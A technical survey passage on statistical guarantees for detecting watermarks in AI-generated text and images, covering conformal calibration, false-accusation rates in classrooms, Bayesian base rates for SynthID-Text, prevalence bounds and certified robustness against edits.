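A small $p_0$ means the score is unusually high for unmarked text, and a small $p_1$ means it is unusually low for marked text. The provider sets separate limits for false attribution (ruling out "unmarked" for unmarked text) and false exclusion (ruling out "marked" for marked text).

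| $p_0 \le \alpha_0$? | $p_1 \le \alpha_1$? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Watermark supported |
| No | Yes | Watermark not supported |
| No | No | Inconclusive |
| Yes | Yes | Inconclusive, with a warning to check for a change in the content or system |

The rank argument applies to each label separately, so each error rate stays within its own limit if the new text is exchangeable with the items in its cell that share its label. The detector can return "inconclusive" as often as necessary to stay within these limits, so a 10% limit on false exclusion does not mean that it catches 90% of marked text.

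Delbianco and colleagues tested the procedure on a simulated tournament watermark with one round and seeds that depend on four preceding tokens. They set limits of 1% for false attribution and 10% for false exclusion. To simulate editing, they replaced each token at random with a fixed probability. The table shows averages over 60 calibration samples of 500 texts per label.

| Entropy | Tokens | Tokens replaced | False attribution | False exclusion | Inconclusive |
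|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 400 | 0% | 0.86% | 9.43% | 1.7% |
| Higher | 400 | 15% | 0.89% | 9.38% | 51.5% |
| Higher | 1,600 | 0% | 0.94% | 9.59% | 5.3% |
| Higher | 1,600 | 15% | 1.05% | 10.00% | 4.9% |
| Lower | 1,600 | 0% | 0.94% | 9.48% | 1.4% |
| Lower | 1,600 | 15% | 0.93% | 9.50% | 51.9% |

Both average error rates match their limits, apart from a little noise. Weak evidence leads to more inconclusive verdicts, not more errors. With 10% of tokens replaced, the detector supported the watermark in 23.9% of marked texts at 200 tokens and 89.9% at 3,200. About two-thirds of the 200-token texts were inconclusive. The inconclusive share in the last row is about ten times that for higher-entropy text with the same length and amount of editing, so length and editing alone do not define a cell adequately.

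The second limit can make results inconclusive even for unedited text. Of the unedited 1,600-token marked texts with higher entropy, 12.3% were inconclusive. Nearly all of these must have scored far above unmarked text but in the bottom tenth of marked text, so the rule excluded both labels. A one-sided test with a 1% target would have flagged almost all of them.

#### Edited text in a cell for clean text

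The procedure fails when it is calibrated on the wrong kind of text. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated on unedited text and then tested marked texts with 15% of their tokens replaced. The false exclusion rate rose from about 10% to between 80% and 99.8%.

These numbers follow from the simulation's parameters. A token keeps its signal only if it and the four tokens before it are intact, which has a probability of $0.85^5$, or 44%. In the higher-entropy texts of 1,600 tokens, editing therefore lowers the average $z$-score from about 7.6 to 3.4. The rule excludes the label "marked" for scores below about 6.3, so it excludes that label for nearly every edited text. At 400 tokens, editing lowers the average from 3.8 to 1.7. The cutoff is near 2.5, and the rule excludes "marked" for about 80% of the edited texts.

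Delbianco and colleagues conclude that the detector reports "watermark not supported" for nearly every marked document, but by their own rule this seems too pessimistic for the longer texts. A score of 3.4 is also too high for unmarked text, for which the cutoff is about 2.3. Under a normal approximation, the rule would exclude both labels for about 85% of the longer edited texts and return "inconclusive" with a warning. At 400 tokens, about three in four would indeed be reported as "not supported", so the warning works best where the original watermark was strong.

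For false attribution, the main danger is not editing but the wrong kind of writing, as in the tests on code and court opinions.

Ten languages, five subjects and six length ranges make 300 cells. Setting a 1% limit in each cell takes at least 29,700 unmarked texts in total, and a reasonably stable limit takes ten times as many. If the key changes, the provider can rescore the unmarked texts but has to generate the marked ones again.

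### Calibrating on what a class allows

Calibration can also help test whether a student used AI beyond what was allowed, whereas a p-value from the key tests only for the watermark. *Watermark in the Classroom* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers a teacher who lets students correct their grammar with AI but not write essays with it. The corrections carry some watermark. In a simulation with Gumbel-max sampling, 4% of human-written essays had a watermark p-value below 5% before the permitted grammar correction, and 25.5% did afterwards. Flagging the corrected essays would correctly identify a watermark, even though the students had broken no rule.

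Xie and colleagues therefore calibrate on essays with permitted edits. The conformal p-value then measures how unusual a submission's watermark would be for a student who followed the rules, and the method controls the rate at which such students are wrongly accused of breaking them. They tested seven levels of assistance, from spelling corrections to expanding a draft into a full essay, mainly on 8,884 essays by nonnative English speakers. With 30 to 200 calibration essays and a 5% target, the false accusation rate averaged about 5% or less.

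Detection depended on how far a student went beyond the rules. If the teacher allowed only grammar correction, the method caught nearly all essays the AI had expanded, even with only 30 calibration essays. It caught fewer than half of the essays in which the AI had corrected grammar and also repaired awkward sentences. More permissive rules make violations harder to detect because the permitted essays carry more watermark.

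A teacher with small classes can pool essays from different assignments, if the assignments are themselves exchangeable. Xie and colleagues' hierarchical method gives each of $K$ past assignments equal weight:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K+1}\left[1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\text{share of essays in assignment } k \text{ with at least as strong a watermark})\right].$$

The smallest possible value is $1/(K+1)$, so a 5% target requires at least 19 past assignments, however many essays each one has.

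### Reweighting a sample

Nonnative speakers pose a further problem, because the same grammar prompt changes more of their words and leaves a stronger watermark. A threshold set mostly on native speakers' essays would accuse them too often. Xie and colleagues try to correct this with weighted conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced. Each calibration item gets a weight proportional to the likelihood ratio

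$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in the new population}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in the calibration population}} ,$$

and the p-value adds up weights instead of counting items. With the correct ratio, the guarantee holds for the new population. In practice, someone has to estimate it.

Xie and colleagues combined 385 essays by native speakers with a few by nonnative speakers, then tested on essays by nonnative speakers. The table gives false accusation rates when the teacher permits only grammar correction and the target rate is 5%. For the two weighted columns, they estimated the difference between the groups from the groups' lower tails and from their means, respectively.

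| Nonnative essays in the sample | Those essays alone | All essays, unweighted | Weighted by tails | Weighted by means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% (cannot flag) | 12.7% | 6.4% | 9.7% |
| 15 | 0% (cannot flag) | 12.7% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| 30 | 3.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

Weighting removed much of the excess but never met the target here. With 30 nonnative essays, it was simpler and safer to calibrate on those alone and ignore the native speakers. This stayed within the target and still caught 99.9% of the expanded essays. Weighting helped more under permissive rules. When students could also have the AI improve their transitions, calibrating on the 30 nonnative essays alone caught 67.8% of expanded essays. The weighted methods caught about 85%, but with false accusation rates of 6.4% and 6.7%.

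Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, which makes the true error rate more variable, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. A common estimate of this size is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. Suppose a sample has 9,900 prose texts and 100 code files, and half of the new content is code. Each code file gets a weight of 50 and each prose text about 0.5, so the effective sample size is about 396, down from 10,000 items. Weighting cannot make the sample representative if it contains no code.

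### The dispute over high-stakes use

Dao and colleagues advise against conformal thresholds where a false positive would do serious harm. They argue that a public detector receives essays, code, reviews and translations from many people, languages and years, and that no calibration sample is exchangeable with all of them. They would instead use p-values that need no assumption about content, with the stricter threshold for PAC-validity. Delbianco and colleagues accept that exchangeability often fails, so they declare which texts the calibration covers and return "inconclusive" for the rest.

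Which side is right depends on whether a detector can identify out-of-scope texts. It can easily measure length and usually recognize a language or a Python file, so a provider could have prevented the worst result in Dao and colleagues' tests by excluding code. It cannot determine how heavily someone edited a text or when it was written, and estimating entropy may require a language model. A person who disputes a verdict may know the text's history but has a stake in the outcome. Dao and colleagues therefore have the stronger case for text of unknown origin.

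Following their advice also sacrifices fairly little detection on SynthID. On 1,000-token texts, the calibrated Bayesian detector caught 100.0% of marked texts at a 1% target, compared with 93.4% for the average score at the PAC threshold. The gap would probably be wider for short texts.

The argument is weaker in a classroom, because a teacher can collect essays on the same assignment from similar students, and only calibration can take permitted AI use into account. But old essays may stop being representative as students change how they use AI. Xie and colleagues also tested only a single round of editing on finished essays, whereas students may consult a model throughout their writing.

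If a detector has a theoretical p-value, a provider can require both the theoretical and calibrated tests to pass by using the larger of their p-values. The detector then flags only content that both tests would flag, so it keeps the key-based guarantee on every kind of content, and calibration still corrects the key's bias on content that resembles the calibration sample. SynthID's Bayesian score has no theoretical p-value, but a provider could pair its calibrated p-value with the average score's theoretical one.

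## The probability that a flagged item is watermarked

A p-value is the chance that an unmarked text would score at least as high as the one observed. A teacher who receives a flag wants to know the chance that the text is watermarked given its score. Calculating that takes two more numbers, the likelihood ratio and the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how often watermarked texts produce the observed result divided by how often unmarked texts do. The base rate is the share of watermarked items among those that reach the detector.

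### From a flag to a probability

Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are watermarked, and the detector has a power of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 47.5 of the watermarked essays and 9.5 of the 950 unwatermarked ones, or 57 in all. About 83% of the flagged essays are watermarked, and about 17% are false positives, even though the detector meets its promised false positive rate of 1%.

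Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

$$\Pr[\text{marked} \mid \text{flag}] = \frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi)\times \text{false positive rate}} .$$

The rule is simpler with odds, because the odds after a flag are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. Here a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95%/1% = 95. The prior odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, so the flag raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

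| Base rate | False positive rate | Flags per 1,000 essays | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 57 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 15 | 32% |
| 5% | 34% | 371 | 13% |

The last row uses the rate that SynthID's Bayesian detector reached on Python code after calibration on web text.

A certificate limits only the false positive rate. The base rate depends on how many people use the watermarked model and on which texts someone chooses to test. If a teacher tests only essays that already look suspicious, the base rate may be one in three, and an essay flagged by the same detector then has a 98% probability of being watermarked. But the teacher's suspicion must not be based on the watermark, or the same evidence is counted twice.

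The calculation must also use the false positive rate of the key in use, not the average over keys. At the PAC threshold of 0.0025%, SynthID's average score had a power of 93.4% in Dao and colleagues' tests. With a base rate of 0.5%, a flag from a typical key is right about 99.5% of the time. But the PAC guarantee is only that 99.5% of keys have a false positive rate of at most 0.5%, and a flag from a key with a rate of 0.5% is right 48% of the time.

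### One p-value, several likelihood ratios

A flag is the same whether the score is just above the threshold or far above it. The exact score is more informative, but using it requires knowing how often watermarked text gets that score.

The 200-token text from the earlier example has 75 green tokens and a p-value of 6.2 in 100,000. Suppose each token of a marked text is green with probability $q$, independently of the others. The likelihood ratio is then

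$$\left(\frac{q}{0.25}\right)^{75}\left(\frac{1-q}{0.75}\right)^{125}.$$

| Green share in marked text ($q$) | Likelihood ratio | Probability at a 5% base rate | At a 0.5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | about 2,000 | 99% | 91% |
| 50% | 3.7 | 16% | 1.8% |
| 60% | 1 in 400,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

The p-value is the same in every row because its calculation doesn't use marked text. If the watermark makes 60% of tokens green, a marked text should have about 120 green tokens. A count of 75 is surprising for unmarked text but far more surprising for marked text. The most likely explanation may be something else, such as a person quoting a watermarked paragraph in their own essay.

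Even the first row gives weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The p-value is 6.2 in 100,000, or about 1 in 16,000, but the likelihood ratio is at most about 2,000 for any value of $q$.

### Evidence in bits

Delbianco and colleagues propose that a detection report state the likelihood ratio on a logarithmic scale. For a score $s$, the evidence in bits is

$$b(s) = \log_2 \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)},$$

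where $f_1$ and $f_0$ are the densities of the score for marked and unmarked text. Each bit doubles the odds that the text is watermarked. Readers can then add their own base rate:

$$\log_2(\text{odds after}) = \log_2(\text{odds before}) + b(s).$$

In log-odds, a base rate of 5% is −4.25 bits, a base rate of 0.5% is −7.64 bits, and a probability of 99% is +6.63 bits. Reaching 99% therefore takes 10.9 bits of evidence from a base rate of 5% and 14.3 bits from a base rate of 0.5%. A school and a court that state different base rates can reach different probabilities from the same report.

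A short text also provides little evidence on this scale. In the higher-entropy texts that Delbianco and colleagues simulated, about 59.5% of the tokens in a marked text had a value of 1, instead of 50%. Their formula gives an average of 0.026 bits per token, or about 5 bits for 200 tokens and 10 for 400. Five bits raise a base rate of 5% to only about 65%. Replacing 15% of the tokens at random reduces the 400-token figure from 10 bits to 2, because the evidence falls with the square of the remaining signal.

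Reporting bits lets readers apply their own base rate, but someone still has to choose $f_1$. The three rows of the table above correspond to +11.0, +1.9 and −18.6 bits for the same text, so a figure in bits is hard to interpret unless the report also states what kind of marked text it assumes, including its length, entropy and amount of editing. The density for unmarked text can also be a problem. It is known far into the tail if it comes from the key, but an estimate from 10,000 sample texts is almost useless for scores that one unmarked text in a million would reach.

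### How SynthID-Text's detector learns a probability

SynthID-Text's Bayesian detector takes the further step of including a base rate and reporting a probability. Its score, as Omidi and colleagues write it, is

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(g \mid \text{marked})}{P(g \mid \text{unmarked})} + \log\frac{P(\text{marked})}{1-P(\text{marked})}\right),$$

where $g$ stands for all the 0s and 1s that the key assigns to the text's tokens in the tournament rounds. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log odds into a probability, so this is Bayes' rule again.

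In unmarked text, each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In marked text, the winner of a match has a 1 with probability 3/4 if the two competitors were different tokens, and 1/2 otherwise. Let $q$ now be the probability that they differed. A 1 then multiplies the likelihood ratio by $1+q/2$, and a 0 multiplies it by $1-q/2$. These factors are 1.5 and 0.5 when $q$ is 1, but when $q$ is 0.1 they are 1.05 and 0.95, so either value barely changes the ratio.

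The detector does not run the language model, so it cannot compute $q$. Instead, it learns from training texts how likely the competitors were to differ in each round, given the token's values in earlier rounds. The Bayesian score therefore gives little weight to late rounds, where the competitors are usually the same token. A plain average weights every round equally, including those that contain only noise. Using a normal approximation, Omidi and colleagues derive that adding rounds eventually lowers the average score's detection power but never lowers the Bayesian score's.

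#### The training data as a base rate

The documentation for the public code, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), says that developers must train the detector separately for each key, on marked and unmarked texts representative of the system's output. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends at least 10,000 examples and tells developers to generate both the marked and unmarked texts with their own model. The record of the code's addition to the Hugging Face library, *Add SynthID (watermerking by Google DeepMind) (#34350)*, lists a switch to Wikipedia text for the unmarked examples. Neither unmarked model output nor Wikipedia text closely resembles student essays.

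The detector's base rate is the share of marked texts in its training data, according to Omidi and colleagues. That share reflects a developer's choice and may be far from the share a teacher faces. Suppose half the training texts were marked. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 in a collection where half the texts are marked. In a collection where 5% are marked, the same evidence gives even odds, or 50%. Where 0.5% are marked, it gives 8.7%. The correction is

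$$\text{new odds} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\text{odds of a mark in the new collection}}{\text{odds of a mark in the training data}},$$

where $s$ is the detector's score. It works only if the learned likelihoods are also right for the new collection. A text with nothing to score gets the training share itself, so this detector would give an empty file a 50% probability of being watermarked.

#### Watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain

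Developers set the two thresholds of Google's published detector to reach chosen false positive and false negative rates, so a verdict of "watermarked" does not correspond to any particular probability that the item is watermarked.

In one experiment, Dathathri and colleagues let the detector abstain on as many texts as it needed to reach 95% power and a 1% false positive rate on the rest. Anyone interpreting such a detector's verdicts also needs to know how often it abstains on each class. Suppose it abstains on half of the 50 marked essays and a quarter of the 950 unmarked ones. It then flags about 24 marked and 7 unmarked essays, so 77% of its flags are right, down from 83%. Fewer than one in ten of the 262 or so essays it abstains on is watermarked, so it would be a mistake to treat an abstention as grounds for mild suspicion.

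### Checking a stated probability

A detector's probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the texts given a probability of 80% should be watermarked. "Calibrating a threshold" means something different, namely setting the threshold to control the false positive rate.

The usual check is a reliability diagram. An evaluator sorts texts into bins by stated probability and plots, for each bin, the share that is actually watermarked. A calibrated detector's points lie on the diagonal. Expected calibration error summarizes the gaps:

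$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{observed share in bin } b - \text{average stated probability in bin } b\bigr| ,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ texts fall in bin $b$.

The table shows results for a hypothetical detector that can output only three different probabilities. It was tested on two sets of 1,000 texts. The first set resembles the detector's training data, and half of its texts are watermarked. The second contains the same kinds of text, but only 50 are watermarked.

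| Stated probability | Marked, when half are marked | Marked, when 5% are marked |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 380 of 400 (95%) | 38 of 76 (50%) |
| 50% | 100 of 200 (50%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| 5% | 20 of 400 (5%) | 2 of 724 (0.3%) |

The calibration error is zero in the first collection and about 16 percentage points in the second, even though the detector treats each kind of text exactly as before and only the base rate has changed. The 16-point figure understates the problem for the texts that could lead to accusations, which are the 76 with a stated probability of 95%. Half of those accusations would be wrong, but these texts contribute only 3.4 of the 16 points because there are so few of them.

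#### Calibration and the false positive rate

The same detector gives 95% to 4% of unmarked texts in both collections. In the first, its probabilities are perfect but its false positive rate is four times a 1% target. Calibration limits the share of *flags* that are wrong, whereas the false positive rate is a share of *unmarked texts*. If a calibrated detector flags every text with a stated probability of at least $t$, then

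$$\text{false positive rate} \le \frac{1-t}{t} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \text{power}.$$

With $t$ at 95% and perfect power, this limit is 0.3% when 5% of texts are watermarked and 47% when 90% are. If 90% of texts are watermarked, a detector that gave every text a 90% probability of being watermarked would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 80% it would flag every unwatermarked text.

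Even when a p-value calculated from the key controls false positives exactly, $1-p$ can be badly wrong as the probability that a text is watermarked. In the first example of this section, a text with a p-value of 0.01 or less would be reported as at least 99% likely to be watermarked, but only 83% of such texts are. Delbianco and colleagues say that a report must never present $1-p$, the raw score or a classifier's confidence as the probability that AI wrote the text.

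#### What the tests of SynthID-Text measure

Dathathri and colleagues' main results are detection power at a 1% false positive rate and the share of texts on which the detector abstains. Omidi and colleagues also study power at a fixed false positive rate. These figures depend only on how the detector ranks texts. Changing every score of 0.99 to 0.6 while keeping the scores in the same order would not change the power at a given false positive rate. The figures are therefore not evidence that a text with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being watermarked.

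Dao and colleagues' results are indirect evidence of a calibration problem. At one threshold, their SynthID detector flagged 1.12% of held-out web text and 34% of code. Even with perfect power, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about 89 for web text and only 2.9 for code. A single conversion from score to probability therefore can't be accurate for both, unless watermarked files happen to be much more common among code than web text.

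Checking this probability directly requires a realistic collection of texts whose watermark status is known. According to *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026), no public collection has a known share of watermarked texts. A provider could build one from its own generation logs, but checking very high probabilities would require a large collection. Supporting a claim of 99.9%, for example, takes about 3,000 texts with that score, all of them watermarked.

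### Estimating the base rate

A provider can also use its watermark to estimate the base rate. For example, BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* suggests that anyone with the key could estimate what share of a journal's abstracts Claude had written or edited.

The share of texts that the detector flags is not a good estimate by itself. In the first example it is 5.7%, while the true share is 5%. The standard correction subtracts the false positive rate and allows for misses:

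$$\frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{power} - \text{false positive rate}} = \frac{5.7\% - 1\%}{95\% - 1\%} = 5\% .$$

This correction works only if the power is known. If users edit their texts and the real power is 50%, the detector flags 3.45% of the essays, and the correction gives an estimate of 2.6%, about half the true share.

Ye therefore calculates a range instead of a single estimate. Let $F$ be the share of documents with a p-value of at most $t$, and let $b$ be an allowance for chance. The range runs from

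$$\frac{F - b - t}{1-t} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{F + b - t}{h - t},$$

where $h$ is the lowest power the detector could have at that threshold. The lower end assumes that the detector catches every watermarked document, so it needs only correct p-values. The upper end needs a value for $h$, and without assumptions about editing there is none. A watermarked document can be so heavily edited that it looks unmarked, and the true share could then be 100%.

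Ye obtains $h$ by assuming a minimum share of tokens that keep their signal, a maximum share that editors replace in place, and a limit on how certain the model is of its next token. The replacements need separate treatment because they can make a Gumbel-max text look *less* watermarked than a human one. The original word had the highest score under the key's random numbers, so any word that replaces it had a lower score.

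Suppose Gumbel-max texts have 200 scored tokens each, at least 30% of the tokens keep their signal, editors replace none in place, and the model never gives any token a probability above 80%. At a threshold of 5%, $h$ is then about 43%. If 24% of 2,000 documents fall below the threshold and $b$ is 3.9 percentage points, the range for the watermarked share is 16% to 60%. Combining several thresholds narrows the range. In Ye's tests on text from two small open models, with 20% of documents watermarked and many of them edited at random, twelve thresholds gave a range of about 14% to 38%, and the true share was inside the range in every trial.

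The assumptions are hard to verify. In Ye's texts, between 10% and 19% of the tokens came from steps where the model gave one token more than 90% probability, which violates the assumed limit on how certain the model can be about the next token. The bounds still held because they need only a weaker condition on whole documents. Green-list texts paraphrased by another model did not meet even this condition, but the bounds held, partly because the allowance for chance was large.

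Such errors matter more in larger collections, because the allowance for chance shrinks while the errors do not. Ye simulated unmarked documents whose p-values were off by at most one percentage point. With 2,000 documents, this did almost no harm. With 100,000 documents and a true share of 5%, the range missed the true share in every trial when small p-values were too rare, and in 90% of trials when they were too common. A fixed key can cause such errors. Measuring the key's behavior on separate human texts corrected the problem in the simulations but widened the range. With 40,000 such texts and accurate p-values, the range grew from 3.4–6.1% to 2.2–7.4%.

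A range for the base rate gives a range for the probability that a flagged item is watermarked. In one of Ye's simulations, with 2,000 documents of 200 scored tokens and a true watermarked share of 5%, a typical range for that share was 2.5% to 10.4%. With a detector that has 95% power and a 1% false positive rate, a flagged document in that collection would have a 71% to 92% probability of being watermarked.

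## Guarantees that hold when the content is altered

Watermarked content often changes before it reaches a detector. Websites compress pictures, people crop them, and writers replace words. Certified robustness is a proof that no alteration below a stated size, called the certified radius, changes the detector's verdict. The proof holds regardless of which tool or person made the alteration.

The false positive bound from the secret key holds however much the content is edited, provided the editor knows nothing about the key. A certified radius covers only small edits, but it usually holds even against someone who knows the key and how the detector works.

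How much protection a radius gives depends on how the size of an alteration is measured. For images, the usual measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the color values. For text, it is usually the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced.

### Randomized smoothing

The decoder of an image watermark is typically a neural network, and nobody can check its response to every possible small change. Randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification, gets around this by adding noise:

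1. The detector makes many copies of the picture and adds random Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every color value in each copy.
2. It runs the decoder on every copy.
3. It aggregates the results, for example by taking the majority value of each bit.
4. It calculates from the spread of the results how far an alteration of a given size could move the aggregate.

The last step works because the noisy copies of a picture and those of a slightly altered version overlap heavily. Suppose the decoder reads a bit correctly in a share $p$ of the noisy copies. After any alteration of size $R$, that share is still at least

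$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $t$. The majority stays correct as long as this exceeds one half, so the certified radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ at 0.1 and $p$ at 95%, the radius is 0.164. An alteration of size 0.1 could lower the 95% to 74% at worst, which is still a majority.

### Upper and lower bounds on matching bits

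A watermark detector relies on the number of matching bits and can tolerate a few wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared several ways of smoothing. One takes a majority vote on each bit. Another, which they call regression smoothing, counts the matching bits in every noisy copy and uses the median count. If the content is then altered by an amount $R$, the median is guaranteed to stay between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ percentiles of the original counts.

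Suppose a picture carries 30 bits, σ is 0.1, and the decoder misreads each bit independently in 5% of the noisy copies. The detector requires 25 of the 30 bits to match.

| Size of alteration | Percentile used | Matches guaranteed by the median | Matches guaranteed bit by bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15.9% | 27 | 30 |
| 0.15 | 6.7% | 27 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 26 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.6% | 25 | 0 |
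| 0.30 | 0.1% | 24 | 0 |

The bit-by-bit guarantee ends at 0.164, because a larger alteration might flip any given bit, and the bound is calculated as if one alteration could flip them all. The median certifies this picture up to about 0.27, because it reflects how rarely noise spoils many bits at once. Regression smoothing likewise gave the best certificates in Jiang and colleagues' experiments.

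The lower bound protects against removal. If a marked picture's lower bound is at or above the threshold, no alteration of that size can hide the watermark. The upper bound protects against forgery, since no such alteration can push an unmarked picture over the threshold if its upper bound is below it. The "certified false negative rate" is the share of marked test pictures whose lower bound is below the threshold. No removal attack of that size can raise the miss rate on the marked test pictures above this share. The certified false positive rate is the share of unmarked pictures whose upper bound is at or above the threshold.

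The tests used three sets of images, from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E. Each set had 10,000 generated images for training, 1,000 for testing, and 1,000 non-AI images, all reduced to 128 by 128 pixels. The underlying watermark was HiDDeN, which trains an encoder and decoder together. Training the decoder on noisy images greatly reduced certified misses. The bounds were weak when the smoothing step added too little noise, and the decoder misread the watermark when it added too much.

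The threshold was a match rate of 0.83, or 25 of 30 bits. Jiang and colleagues report a false positive rate below 1 in 10,000 at this threshold when there is no attack, but random bits match at least 25 of the 30 about 1.6 times in 10,000.

The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, no picture can have a certified radius above about 0.32 when σ is 0.1, even if every copy decodes perfectly. For changes larger than that, both certified error rates are 100%. Running the decoder 10,000 times per picture also takes a lot of computation. Jiang and colleagues cut the number of copies to 100 for their tests against actual attacks.

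### What *RAW* calls a false positive

*RAW* combines smoothing with conformal calibration. Its null hypothesis is that the image *is* watermarked, so what it calls a false positive is usually called a miss. Its theorem limits how often removal succeeds but not how often the detector flags unmarked images, so a detector that flagged every image would satisfy it.

The method starts from a classifier that scores how likely an image is to carry the watermark. The detector averages this score over noisy copies and applies $\Phi^{-1}$ to the average. An alteration of size γ can then move the result by at most γ/σ. To set the threshold, the provider scores $n$ watermarked images, finds the value that a share

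$$\alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of them fall below, and lowers it by γ/σ to allow for the alteration. If new watermarked images come from the same population, the miss rate is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample.

An earlier version of *RAW* printed that last adjustment with the opposite sign, which would have raised the threshold. That version also lists measured miss rates of 0.42%, 0.89%, 4.3% and 9.5% for targets of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The measured rates are close to the targets, but certifying the lowest targets requires very large samples. With δ at 5%, the expression above is positive for a 1% target only if $n$ exceeds 18,444, and for a 0.5% target only if it exceeds 73,777. The experiments trained on 500 images per dataset and tested on 1,000 marked ones, so the theorem probably does not cover the two lowest measured rates.

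The radius in these tests was 0.001 on a color scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit picture stores each color value in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. The smallest possible change to such a picture, one step in one color value of one pixel, is about four times the radius, so the guarantee as tested doesn't cover any alteration of it.

### Compression and cropping

The larger radii also look less impressive under the same comparison. The table gives sizes for a color picture of 128 by 128 pixels, which has 49,152 color values, and assumes that these values run from 0 to 1.

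| Alteration | Size |
|---|---|
| Radius tested in *RAW* | 0.001 |
| One step in one color value | 0.004 |
| Rounding every value to the nearest of the 256 levels | about 0.25 |
| Largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies support at σ = 0.1 | 0.32 |
| A typical error of 1% of the brightness range in every value | 2.2 |
| Moving the picture by one pixel, if neighboring values typically differ by 5% | 11 |

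Compression can easily cause a 1% error, which is hard to see but about seven times the largest radius. Cropping causes a larger error by this measure, because it moves every remaining pixel relative to the frame.

A detector can still find the watermark in an image altered by more than the certified radius. When Jiang and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality setting from 99 to 20, their smoothed detector missed almost no watermarks, while the miss rate of the original HiDDeN detector rose to 25%. The random noise used for smoothing explains much of this. At σ = 0.1 its size is about 22, far larger than any certified radius, and the decoder has to cope with it on every copy of the image. The certificate, however, has to allow for the most damaging direction of change, which random noise and ordinary compression are unlikely to hit.

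The radius is therefore a poor guide to everyday use. It matters most against an attacker who searches for the weakest direction, but that attacker can go beyond 0.32 because much larger changes are also invisible.

### Newer certificates for images

One response is to measure the size of a change differently. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) certifies pixel changes and geometric changes separately. Six numbers describe any combination of rotation, scaling, shearing and shifting. The detector repeatedly adds noise to these numbers, warps the picture to match, and takes a majority vote on whether the watermark is present. The certified radius is again $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, but it now bounds the change in the six numbers.

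A rotation of 5 degrees about the center has a size of only 0.12 on this scale, although it changes almost every pixel. With σ at 0.1, the detector could certify this rotation if it recognized the watermark in about 89% of randomly warped copies. Such warps are far closer to what people do to pictures. However, the certificate covers geometric changes or pixel changes but not both at once, and real editing often combines them. Software also has to estimate new pixel values after each warp, so treating a warp as a shift in six numbers is a simplification.

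Zhang and colleagues also found that robust training, including the noisy training that smoothing relies on, made the watermark easier to copy from one person's picture onto another. Such a forged picture can be far from any unmarked original, so a certificate against small forgeries gives no protection. The researchers propose a change to the training that reduces the problem.

*Spread them Apart* (2025) needs no noise. It ties each bit to a pair of pixels chosen using a secret, and the bit is safe as long as every pixel changes by less than half the difference between the two. For example, a bit whose pixels differ by 0.08 survives if every pixel changes by less than 0.04. If fewer than $k$ pairs have gaps too small to withstand a change, it erases fewer than $k$ bits. The certificate allows small changes to all pixels at once, which suits compression better, but cropping or rotation moves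 the pixels out of place. The paper suggests adding watermarks in properties of the picture that cropping and rotation do not affect.

Researchers have also applied the same mathematics outside images. *MARCO* (2026) uses the radius formula for watermarks in the three-dimensional structures of generated proteins. *Cert-LAS* (2026) adds the noise to a model's parameters, which certifies that small changes to the model will not remove its owner's mark. This certificate does not cover marks in the pictures the model produces. Xu and colleagues' certificate covers only false positives, and they tested robustness to cropping, JPEG compression and seven other changes by experiment.

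### Edit guarantees for text

Text allows a much simpler certificate because, when a detector adds up token scores, each edit can lower the total by only a limited amount. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) used this property in Unigram, a green-list watermark described in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*. Unigram uses the same green list whatever the preceding tokens are, so replacing a token changes only that token's score.

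If a 200-token text has 178 green tokens and half the vocabulary is on the green list, $z$ is 11.0, about the score of a sample text in the paper. The default threshold of 6 requires 143 green tokens. The worst possible edit replaces a green token with a red one and lowers the count by one, so the detector still flags the text after any 35 edits, but a 36th could hide the watermark.

The theorem gives a general formula. If an editor makes η edits to a text of $n$ tokens, and η is not too large, then

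$$z_{\text{after}} \ge z_{\text{before}} - \frac{(1+\gamma/2)\,\eta}{\sqrt{n\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}} ,$$

which guarantees detection after 28 edits in this example. The paper prints the formula without the factor $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ under the root, and that version can't be right for the $z$-score it defines. It would promise that the text survives 56 edits, when 36 well-chosen replacements are enough to hide the watermark.

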